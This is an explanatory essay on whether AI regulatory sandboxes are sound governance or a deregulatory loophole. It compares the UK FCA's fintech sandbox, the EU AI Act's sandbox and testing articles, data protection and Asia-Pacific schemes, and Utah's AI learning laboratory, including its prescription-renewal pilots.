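# Are AI regulatory sandboxes a sound way to govern AI or a deregulatory loophole?

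## What a regulatory sandbox is and what the financial ones achieved

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a firm tests a product under special terms agreed with a regulator. The idea comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which authorises financial firms and polices how they treat customers, announced the first sandbox in November 2015 and opened it to applicants in 2016. Other countries quickly copied it. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. Regulators have since tried the same approach with self-driving vehicles, legal services and artificial intelligence.

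Supporters see a sandbox as a way for regulators to learn about a technology before they write rules for it, while critics see it as a way for firms to escape existing rules. They disagree partly because programmes called sandboxes offer quite different things.

### Advice, lenience and exemption

Compliance support is advice on how to meet rules that remain fully in force. Enforcement relief is a regulator's promise not to penalise specified breaches, or to penalise them less, while the rule remains law. A waiver exempts a named firm from a specified rule for a set time.

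Imagine a start-up whose chatbot interviews loan applicants and decides within minutes whether to lend. Suppose the law requires every lender to give rejected applicants the specific reasons, and the start-up is unsure whether its chatbot can do this reliably.

With compliance support, the regulator's staff read sample conversations and explain what counts as a specific reason. If the chatbot still gets it wrong, the start-up faces the same fine as any bank. With enforcement relief, the regulator agrees in writing not to fine the start-up for poor explanations during a one-year trial, provided it reports and corrects each failure. The duty still exists, so a rejected applicant or another authority may be able to enforce it, depending on the law. A waiver removes the duty for this lender for the year. The applicant then has no right to an explanation unless the regulator attaches a substitute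 requirement to the waiver.

Real programmes mix these. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, describe the usual package as some combination of lighter rules, limits on liability, advice and faster decisions. The EU's AI sandboxes lean towards compliance support and Utah's AI learning laboratory towards enforcement relief, while Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act relies on waivers. To compare them fairly, one has to put the same five questions to each:

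1. What does the regulator lift, if anything?
2. Who decides which firms get in and on what terms?
3. Who pays if the product harms someone?
4. How long may the test run, and how many people may it reach?
5. Do the lessons reach firms outside the sandbox?

The fifth question concerns regulatory learning, which means using what a test reveals to write, change or repeal rules for everyone. If a sandbox lifts a rule for one firm and nobody else learns anything from the test, it is hard to distinguish from a favour to that firm.

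### How the FCA's sandbox works

In the first round, 69 firms applied and the FCA accepted 24, Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*. Not all were start-ups; the banks HSBC and Lloyds were also accepted. Firms originally entered in two cohorts a year, until the FCA began taking applications all year round in August 2021, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*.

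The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the current procedure. A firm describes its product and test plan in an online form. Staff check within two or three weeks whether the application meets the entry criteria, and a panel of senior FCA officials then takes eight to twelve weeks to assess it in full. A firm that fails the initial check gets no detailed feedback, and the FCA has no appeal process. An accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare. If its product involves a regulated activity, such as lending, it must also apply for restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test. Tests normally last about six months. Afterwards the firm has three months to send the FCA a final report, and it can apply to have the restrictions on its licence removed.

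The FCA's sandbox lifts fewer requirements than its name might suggest. The agency's *Regulatory Sandbox* page warns applicants that entry does not exempt them from regulation and that they must work out for themselves how to comply. But the FCA can do more than advise. Its 2017 *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists four tools: restricted authorisation, individual guidance, rule waivers and letters promising no enforcement action. The sandbox can therefore provide all three kinds of help, so critics and defenders can both describe it accurately while referring to different tools.

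There is also no single rule for who pays when a test harms customers. In its 2015 plan the FCA considered four approaches, summarised in the law firm RPC's *Built on sand?* (2015): relying on customers' informed consent, setting compensation terms case by case, leaving the ordinary complaints and compensation schemes in place, or making firms agree in advance to cover losses and prove they had the capital. In practice it tailored safeguards to each test, including extra capital and security testing. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* describes the safeguards used for automated financial advice. One firm's software sent customers a recommendation with a warning not to act on it until they received a second notification. Other firms had qualified human advisers check the software's output, and could then correct the algorithm.

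Firms outside the sandbox learn less from it. The FCA keeps each firm's proposal confidential. It has published general reports, but Knight and Mitchell found no detailed legal analysis in them that another firm could use.

### What the funding studies show

A team of mostly economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, wrote the best-known evaluation. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examines whether entering the FCA's sandbox helped financial technology ("fintech") firms raise money between 2014 and mid-2019.

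The FCA chooses firms it considers innovative, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. The economists instead made two narrower comparisons. The first used only sandbox firms, 56 after data cleaning, and compared those that had already entered with those that would enter in a later cohort. The second matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

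Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. Entry was associated with an increase of about 15% in capital raised, which the economists put at $700,000 for the average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, against an average of about 6%. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports better survival and more patents.

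The 15% estimate warrants some caution. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and the regression uses the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on the unit of money used. Cornelli and colleagues got similar results with other statistical methods, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its exact size.

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts but reached a different conclusion about the sandbox's effect. They matched each sandbox firm with a start-up from the same industry and founding year, which gave them 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. Sandbox firms had more employees and raised money more often than their matches, but they showed no significant improvement after entry. A comparison of earlier and later entrants also found no significant improvement. These results suggest that the FCA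 picked good firms but did little to help them grow faster. The two teams used different controls, which may explain part of the difference in their findings, and a sample of 38 pairs could easily miss a modest effect.

Even if the larger estimate is right, it measures only the capital that firms raise. An investor will pay more for a firm that faces less regulatory risk, whether the risk fell because the product improved or because the regulator was lenient. The lending chatbot could attract millions in capital while its borrowers took on debts they could not repay. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability, and no study discussed here has evaluated them since.

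### Who turned up

Take-up varied widely. Nabil (2025), in *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, reports that at least ten US states created fintech sandboxes and that several had admitted nobody by late 2021. Arizona had admitted 11 firms, and Hawaii had admitted 16 to its digital currency programme. Over the same period, the UK had admitted more than 100 and Hong Kong more than 200. Arizona's programme stayed small, with one current and 13 former participants in April 2025.

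This is partly because of the size of the market and partly because what a US state can offer has limited value. Knight and Mitchell point out that a firm with relief from Arizona still has to worry about federal regulators, whom Arizona cannot bind.

Utah's sandbox for legal services did much better. The Utah Supreme Court's innovation office opened it in August 2020 and let firms without lawyer owners do work such as completing marriage, business and immigration forms. It admitted 31 firms within a year. Nabil credits clear eligibility rules, broad access and steady contact with the regulator. A simpler explanation fits at least as well, which is that the court controlled the rule that kept these firms out, so its relief was worth having. The 31 admissions show demand for that relief but don't measure the quality of the legal help people received.

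### Allen's case against the fintech sandbox

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, has criticised sandboxes since 2019. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), she reviews ten years of them and concludes that they have done little for the public. She mainly disputes the claim that regulators learn from them.

Because firms choose whether to apply, a regulator learns nothing from a sandbox about firms that designed their products to obey the law and did not need one, or about firms that insist the law does not cover them. Allen argues that a regulator can learn without relaxing rules. Many agencies already run "innovation hubs", which advise new firms without exempting them from any rules. She cites a 2019 report for the United Nations which found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators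 interviewed for the report had badly underestimated the cost of running a sandbox.

Another risk is capture, the tendency of regulators to put the industry's interests before the public's. An agency that has publicly selected a firm has a stake in its success. It learns about the technology mostly from the firm and may be slow to share bad news with other agencies.

Allen's most damaging example, which draws on research by Doug Sarro, another law professor, shows that a sandbox's time limit depends on the regulator's willingness to enforce it. Provincial regulators in Canada admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to their sandboxes, and when the trials ended, the platforms still could not comply with securities law. The regulators had to either close businesses that by then had customers and staff or let the exemptions continue, and they chose to let them continue.

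In defence of sandboxes, Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes at length, argues that legislation is too slow for AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, whereas a regulator can adjust a sandbox as the technology changes. Even Allen accepted, in the abstract of her 2020 article *Sandbox Boundaries*, that weaker protection may be justifiable if regulators learn enough from the trial to protect consumers better. A live test can also reveal things that a meeting with a start-up cannot. In the FCA's trials, for example, human advisers checked automated recommendations produced for real customers.

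That last example supports sandboxes more than it supports waivers, because the advisers could find the software's errors without anyone suspending the rules on suitable advice. Allen's argument is strong against waiving rules when a useful test doesn't require it, but weaker against supervised trials themselves. The Canadian case shows that exemptions can outlast their purpose, though we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

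Her argument is weaker in places when she extends it to AI. She doubts that generative AI brings enough benefit to justify relaxing protections, but she supports this with errors and disappointing sales from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have made that evidence outdated. Her worries about selection and capture do not depend on that evidence. Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, makes the critique more bluntly. Its *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026) calls the sandbox "a convenient mechanism for evading compliance" with consumer protection and other laws.

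### The firms left outside

Knight and Mitchell like innovation and think many financial rules are too heavy, but they have a different worry about sandboxes. They see a paradox, because a sandbox must offer firms something valuable or none will join, but whatever it offers puts rivals outside it at a disadvantage. This advantage over firms that must follow the ordinary rules is called regulatory privilege.

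If two lenders have similar chatbots and only one enters the sandbox, that lender gets a quick restricted licence and starts to build a customer base while the other spends the same months and a good deal of money on a full licence. The lender in the sandbox also gets free answers from the regulator, while the other has to pay a law firm for its best guess. If both make the same mistake, only the lender outside the sandbox may face a penalty. The lender inside also has good reason to lobby for a small sandbox, because the privilege is worth more when fewer firms hold it.

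The BIS economists concluded that investors treated entry to the sandbox as a certificate of quality. That is a success if the aim is to fund start-ups, but it puts equally good rivals outside the sandbox at a disadvantage. The FCA seems aware of this risk, since it now discourages applications from firms that want an endorsement.

Hellmann and colleagues, however, found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the firms outside raised money a year later. They suggest that rivals copy what the regulator has accepted. When the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, later platforms knew that they could probably do the same. If that is typical, sandboxes also help firms outside them.

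The finding is encouraging but not conclusive. The statistical link appears in only some quarters, and an industry that was about to boom for unrelated reasons might also have sent more firms to the sandbox. An industry total can also rise while a sandbox firm's closest competitor suffers. The crowdfunding account also depends on rivals learning what the regulator accepted and being free to do the same, and a waiver granted to one firm doesn't give its rivals that freedom.

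Knight and Mitchell would keep sandboxes but open them to any firm that meets objective criteria, as Australia's original licensing exemption did, and make the terms as short as the question at hand allows. They want regulators to publish their reasoning promptly, leaving out trade secrets, and to treat firms that acted in good faith the same whether they were inside or outside the sandbox.

### What may not carry over to AI

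The FCA's sandbox was workable largely because of how Britain regulates finance. A firm needs authorisation before it can lend, so the FCA can grant a restricted licence that lets it test a product by lending a little. AI developers generally need no licence to release a product, so a regulator has no licence to restrict. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had the same problem with its own sandbox. Knight and Mitchell explain that because the bureau does not license firms, it instead offered statements that a product complied with the law, with protection from liability for firms that kept to the terms. A regulator that does not issue licences has to rely on advice, waivers or promises about enforcement, and the dispute over loopholes concerns the last two.

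Nabil notes that a single AI application can also fall under several US agencies at once, each with expertise the others lack. The lending chatbot raises questions of credit, discrimination and privacy law, and relief from one agency leaves the firm answerable to the others. Joint testing has had poor results in finance, where an international network of regulators invited firms in 2020 to test products in several countries at once. According to Allen, 23 regulators considered 38 applications, nine firms passed the assessment and two reached live testing. No second round had followed by 2025.

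The limits on a test are also harder to set for a general-purpose AI model. A new lender can agree to serve a few hundred borrowers for six months, and the regulator can see what happened to them. A general-purpose model may already have millions of users asking about medicine, law and homework. A regulator can still cap one use, such as lending, but would learn little about the other uses from a good result there.

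## Sandboxes that help firms comply: the EU, data protection authorities and Asia-Pacific

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to offer firms a sandbox, but firms don't have to use one. Many of the Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Before a company sells such a system, it must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The lending chatbot would probably count as high-risk. A sandbox would let the chatbot's developer work through those requirements with a regulator before launch.

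### From sandbox plan to exit report

The Act leaves the detailed admission rules to the European Commission, the EU's executive, but *Article 58* sets minimum terms for them. A sandbox must be open to any developer that meets transparent and fair criteria, and the national authority must answer applications within three months. Small firms pay nothing apart from exceptional costs.

Once admitted, the developer agrees on a sandbox plan with the authority. Article 57, reproduced as amended in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires the plan to include safeguards and a time limit. The Act sets no maximum length or number of users, but the authority must choose a period that suits the project and can extend it. For the lending chatbot, the plan might start with old loan applications and then move on to a few hundred volunteers.

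During the test, the authority explains what the Act requires and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the chatbot unfairly rejected people from one ethnic group, the developer would have to correct it. If no correction worked, the authority could suspend or end the test, and would then have to inform the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI. Where a test uses personal data, the data protection authority must also help supervise it.

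Afterwards the authority writes an exit report on what the developer did and the results. The developer can use this report as evidence in its conformity assessment, and inspectors must take it "positively into account" and speed up their work within reason. But Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the report creates no presumption of conformity, so inspectors do not have to start by assuming that the system complies. A company can get that presumption by following officially recognised technical standards, once they exist.

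Other firms may never see the report, because it becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. Even the Commission needs the developer's consent to read it. National authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, covering incidents, good practice and lessons. Outsiders should therefore get general lessons, but they may not get the legal reasoning in individual cases. Knight and Mitchell found the same gap in the FCA's publications.

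### Is it support or exemption?

Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, concludes that the AI Act's relevant requirements still apply inside a sandbox, though she thinks the drafting could be clearer. Her main evidence is that authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act if it kept to its sandbox plan and followed official guidance in good faith. That protection would make little sense if the requirements did not apply. If another regulator actively supervised the test and advised on the law it enforces, the protection covers fines under that law too.

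This adds enforcement relief to compliance support. It is not a waiver, because the developer can still be found to have broken the law, and anyone the test harms can still claim damages under ordinary liability rules. A borrower whom the chatbot wrongly turned down might win compensation even if the developer had followed the regulator's advice. Ahern worries that this liability will deter firms and suggests requiring participating firms to take out insurance. Insurance would matter as much to the people in the test, since a start-up may not have the money to compensate them.

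Article 59 of the Act goes beyond lenience over fines. It lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, which data protection law normally restricts. It covers only projects in the public interest, in fields such as health, transport safety and the environment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) summarises the main conditions: the data must be necessary, and the developer must keep it secure, not share it with outsiders and delete it after use. Article 59 is the closest thing to an exemption in the sandbox articles, but the Act sets its limits, so a regulator can't loosen them for a favoured firm. A commercial lending chatbot would struggle to qualify, and Ahern suspects that the conditions will deter many projects that could qualify.

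The other is live testing. The Act does not treat an authorised real-world trial as putting a product on the market, so the duties that begin at that point do not yet apply. Article 60 also allows developers of high-risk systems to run such trials outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months with one possible extension of the same length. The developer submits a plan to the national authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the trial counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time without giving a reason. Police trials can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the system from being tested.

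The EU model mostly helps firms comply with the rules rather than exempting them. Participants get some privileges that their rivals lack, but a product that leaves the sandbox must meet the same requirements as any other.

The EU does not take this approach to every sandbox. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed general principles for sandboxes, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Ahern's reason for treating AI differently is that suspending a rule makes more sense when regulators are still working out what the rules should be, as in some energy trials, whereas the AI Act already sets rules and firms mainly need help applying them.

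### A later deadline and one confirmed sandbox

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get their sandboxes running. Nine days before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus, which moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It also lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. Companies may now run live trials of AI in more types of regulated products, such as medical devices, and member states may authorise such trials for products such as aircraft.

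*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), an April briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists one working sandbox in the EU, in Spain. Five other countries were building theirs, four had said they would and 16 had announced no plans. These figures come from Ahern's survey of public information in mid-2025 and add up to only 26 of the 27 member states, so the number of working sandboxes may well be higher by now. The count also depends on what qualifies as a working sandbox. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, described Denmark's as operational in May 2025.

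Spain received 44 applications to its sandbox in a call that closed in January 2025 and accepted 12. Ahern reports that the accepted systems included tools for assessing credit risk, recognizing faces, checking job applications and transcribing emergency calls. Officials wanted a range of sectors, and innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of an applicant's score. Spain's AI agency drew on the tests to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, according to Marcelin, so firms that had not been admitted also benefited.

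### What data protection authorities had already tried

Data protection authorities in Norway, France and the UK ran similar sandboxes before the AI Act existed. These authorities enforce the law on how organisations use personal information. Most AI products that make decisions about people need such information, so the authorities had already faced many of the same questions.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, began its sandbox in 2021 and has picked a theme for each round, including health, education and AI in public services. Its lawyers and engineers advise on a project while its designers can still change it, and the CNIL states explicitly that participants get no exemption. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which started its sandbox in 2019, goes further by not taking immediate enforcement action against participants that accidentally breach data protection law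 while developing their products in the sandbox. This relief is mild, unlike the waivers proposed for the UK's AI Growth Lab.

Norway's Datatilsynet accepted its first AI sandbox projects in 2021. One came from NAV, the national labour and welfare administration, which has to decide whether people on long-term sick leave need a meeting about returning to work. NAV thought it was holding many unnecessary meetings. It wanted a machine-learning model to predict how long each person's absence would last, so that staff could call in only the people who needed one.

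A public body needs a legal basis for each use it makes of personal data, and NAV planned two uses. It would train the model on the records of many people whose sick leave had ended and who would gain nothing from it, then use current claimants' data to make predictions about them. Datatilsynet concluded in its 2022 exit report that NAV had a legal basis for using such a model to support its decisions, but was much less sure that the law let NAV train one on the old records.

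Datatilsynet published this reasoning, along with advice on checking the model for discrimination and explaining its predictions to staff and claimants. Any other public body planning to train a model on its own files could read it. The sandbox was useful here because it found a gap in the law and left it for legislators to fill. A regulator with the power to grant waivers might have let NAV proceed, and other agencies would not have learned what the law allowed them to do.

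### Singapore's tests, and waivers in Japan and South Korea

Singapore has no general AI law comparable to the EU's, so its AI sandboxes have few rules to relax. Instead, they help companies learn how to test generative AI products, which companies often don't know how to do. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a body it set up to develop testing tools, launched a sandbox for evaluating generative AI in 2023. In 2025 they ran an assurance pilot that matched 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and then turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox.

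The pilot's published lessons were mostly about method. Companies had to work out which failures mattered for their own product and could not assume that suitable test data existed. They often had to check a system's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Many used one language model to grade another's output, which saved time but needed careful human checking. Developers outside the pilot can also apply these lessons, and nobody had to give up a legal protection to produce them. The pilot's weakness is that a company can get poor results and still release its product unless another law forbids it.

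Japan and South Korea instead use sandboxes to test new technology that may not fit existing rules. Japan's scheme, which began in 2018, lets companies run trials under an approved plan with a limited group of participants, and related schemes can grant exceptions to the rules. The electric scooter company Luup ran early trials on university campuses and later used an exception to put scooters on public roads. Japan then changed its traffic law, and since July 2023 low-speed scooters have had their own legal category.

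South Korea's programme has operated since 2019. A company can ask which rules apply to its product, seek a temporary permit if no suitable rules exist, or apply for an exemption to run a trial that a rule would otherwise prevent. Exemptions last up to two years, and the government can extend them once. Participants must carry liability insurance, which is the protection Ahern recommends for the EU. Traffic law treated delivery robots as vehicles and kept them off pavements, for example, so companies tested them under exemptions. This continued until 2023, when the law changed to allow robots that meet safety requirements on pavements. The government has also let developers of self-driving technology train AI on street video with unblurred faces.

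These two examples suggest that waivers can benefit more than the firms that receive them, since in both countries the trials preceded a change that competitors could use too. But they are successes that the schemes' supporters like to cite, and the result of a scooter trial is fairly easy to observe. People whose faces appear in training video may never find out, and it is hard to say what a trial would have to show to justify changing the law on their privacy. A compliance sandbox avoids that problem, but it cannot test anything that the law forbids.

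### Why firms might stay away

The slow start is the easiest criticism to document. Marcelin notes that the Commission published draft rules for running the sandboxes only in December 2025 and had not adopted them by the following April, so governments had to plan without final rules. A delay until 2027 leaves less time for lessons from the sandboxes to shape how authorities apply the Act. But according to the omnibus, the technical standards are late too. Until they are finished, companies can't use them to gain a presumption of conformity, which makes a regulator's advice more useful.

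Staffing may prove harder to fix than the timetable. To judge the lending chatbot, an authority needs people who understand machine learning, credit, discrimination law and data protection, and AI companies compete to hire some of them. The Act requires governments to provide sufficient resources, but that does not increase the supply of experts. It also lets countries share a sandbox, which would suit the smaller ones. Spain had places for barely a quarter of its applicants, even though sandboxes are meant to keep up with demand under the Act.

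Those 44 applications are also the best available evidence against the objection that firms have no reason to join. Ahern lists several reasons they might not. A participant has to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who may also be dealing with its competitors, and who may find faults it would rather not disclose. It gets no certificate at the end. Large companies can pay for legal advice and private testing instead, and some advisers have told her that such firms may see the sandbox as duplicating work. Spain's figures show that some developers want help despite all this, but one call in one country is too little evidence to judge whether interest will last or extends to large companies.

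If demand is weak, authorities may compete for applicants by being lenient. Ahern expects developers to shop around for the country with the easiest sandbox, and the Act increases the incentive to do so because participation in one country must have the same legal effect in all the others. The Act also requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation. An authority that has spent months helping a developer may be reluctant to write a damning exit report.

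The Act offers some protection against this. The exit report does not bind the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, so a lenient authority can't simply pass a bad system on to the rest of Europe. The Commission's common rules should also narrow the differences between countries. It is not yet known whether they will be enough, because almost no exit reports exist to compare. Even when more reports exist, the confidentiality rules will make it hard for anyone outside government to see which authorities are too generous.

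## Sandboxes that relax rules by agreement: Utah, Texas and the UK

Utah built its AI sandbox for products that existing rules would block. SB 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), authorizes the sandbox under the legal name "learning laboratory". The law took effect in May 2024 and created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce to run it. The office chooses subjects to study, signs agreements with firms and reports to legislators every November on its findings and the laws it would change.

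The laboratory's main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which a firm agrees to safeguards and reporting in return for reduced penalties or other relief.

### What Utah can relax

Any firm that uses or wants to use AI in Utah may apply for regulatory relief. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, requires applicants to show that they have the technical skill to run the product responsibly and enough money to meet their obligations. They also need a plan for monitoring risks, a test limited in size and length, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of relaxing a rule. Healthcare firms submit a proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more and give officials a working version to attack, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The office can grant relief only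 if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs.

SB 149 originally described the relief mostly as leniency over penalties, such as lower fines or time to correct a breach before a fine. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) replaced that definition. An agreement now lets a firm use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with it, which is broad enough to cover a waiver. But in its health agreements, the office describes the relief as a limit on what state regulators will enforce, and patients keep their right to sue, so most of what Utah has granted so far is enforcement relief.

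The 2026 amendments tightened the programme in some places and loosened it in others. The office must now audit participants regularly. It can also sign a "joint interpretation agreement", in which the firm and its regulator settle how a law applies to the product, an arrangement closer to compliance support. But a firm can now get two 12-month extensions instead of one, so a test can last three years. The law also no longer requires each agreement to limit the number of users. It now says only that an agreement "may include" such a limit, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* still says every agreement must cover it.

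Legislators also repealed the requirement that firms immediately report consumer harm. The office has written a similar duty into the contracts for its newest health pilots, which must report severe incidents within 24 hours. Patients in those pilots may be no worse off, but officials can change a contract more easily than a statute.

### Seven firms, all in health

Utah has signed agreements with at least seven firms. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* names the first three as ElizaChat, Dentacor and Doctronic, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes pilots with four more.

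| Firm | What its AI does | A notable term or aim |
|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | Talks to school students about emotions, relationships and goals | 30 days to correct conversations that stray into licensed therapy |
| Dentacor | Helps diagnose certain dental conditions | Tests whether hygienists can make some diagnoses without a dentist |
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions | A doctor approves every renewal in the first phase |
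| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants | Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | A doctor approves every renewal in the first phase |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams and gels | Two doctors approve every prescription in the first stage |
| Expect Fitness | Screens symptoms and recommends physical therapy exercises | Conservative exercises only |

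The office says the sandbox is open to every regulated field and that health dominates because its rules are so extensive. Another reason is that Utah licenses health professionals, so it controls the rule that blocks these firms. It also controlled the rule that blocked firms in its sandbox for legal services. The lending chatbot would gain less from Utah's sandbox because the state can't waive the federal requirement to give rejected applicants reasons.

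### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Doctronic's agreement has drawn the most public scrutiny. A patient proves their identity on a website and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicine and medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either sends a renewal to a local pharmacy or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

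Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Under the agreement, a doctor approves each renewal in the first phase, and in the second the chatbot may send renewals straight to the pharmacist. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name in both phases. Doctronic must either have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself. The state accepts no liability, and Doctronic may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. An injured patient can therefore sue in the usual way, but if Doctronic insures itself, compensation from that insurance depends on the firm having the money.

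The test for moving between phases was weak at first. Doctronic could ask to move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but JD Supra counted 192 medicines on Doctronic's list, an average of 1.3 prescriptions per medicine. A few popular drugs could have accounted for nearly all of the prescriptions. The office has since required 250 for each group of medicines, and it must still approve the move. The office also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list.

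Even 250 cases reveal little about rare errors. If doctors found no dangerous mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The pilots also measure how often doctors agree with the AI, but a doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may overlook the same problem the AI missed.

About three months after the January 2026 launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the AI had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to patients as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

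The update is reassuring about the supervised phase, but a doctor was still approving every prescription, so it couldn't show what happens without that approval. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most of the work of measuring them to later phases. It had only anecdotes about features such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

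### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They worried about automatic renewals of medicines that can have side effects or interact with other drugs. They also objected to how the state had launched the pilot. Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. None of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the pilot was a doctor.

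Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), thanking the members for their expertise and promising to address their concerns. But the state refused to stop the pilot, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). The law allowed this because it requires the signature of the agency that regulates the field, here the Division of Professional Licensing, and doesn't give the medical board a veto.

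The office now calls the exchange "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem with it". It presents new proposals to a working group from the board, consults outside clinicians and plans to have independent evaluators vet future applications. These changes are sensible, and they make the decision to launch Doctronic without the board harder to defend. Two state agencies still make the final decision, and one of them has the job of encouraging innovation.

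Supporters think the critics overlook what a pilot can reveal about the existing rules. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that trying another way of renewing prescriptions shows which steps protect patients and which only cause delay. That is a good reason to run the pilot, but its results need to be compared with ordinary renewals, including how often patients go without medicine while waiting for a doctor. The office had not yet collected robust evidence of that kind when it published its update.

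Doctronic may also need federal approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and some experts told the Associated Press that the agency has authority over Doctronic's product. The firm regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah's office correctly says that its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's powers, but that doesn't settle whether Doctronic needs the agency's approval.

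In October 2026 the state moved on to harder cases, approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Nolla Health's pilot is the first in which an AI issues initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Choosing a treatment leaves more room for error than continuing one that a doctor has already chosen. The office has kept the stakes low by limiting Nolla to adults with milder acne and to medicines applied to the skin. Doctors must approve each prescription in advance until they have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's decisions over hundreds of cases.

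### Did the laboratory shape Utah's chatbot law?

Utah's best evidence of regulatory learning comes from its work on mental health, the first subject on the office's agenda. Staff began by talking to local health providers, national companies and start-ups about how to oversee AI in therapy, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI*. In December 2024 the office signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, whose app talks with teenagers. Those conversations could become therapy, which requires a licence, so the agreement gave the firm 30 days to correct any that did, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. In return, ElizaChat had to refer severe cases to a trusted adult.

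The office then finished its study and sent recommendations to legislators, who passed HB 452 in March 2025. The law requires suppliers of mental-health chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI, and restricts what suppliers can do with users' personal information. It also offers a defence to firms accused of practising therapy without a licence if they have written, followed and filed a detailed safety policy.

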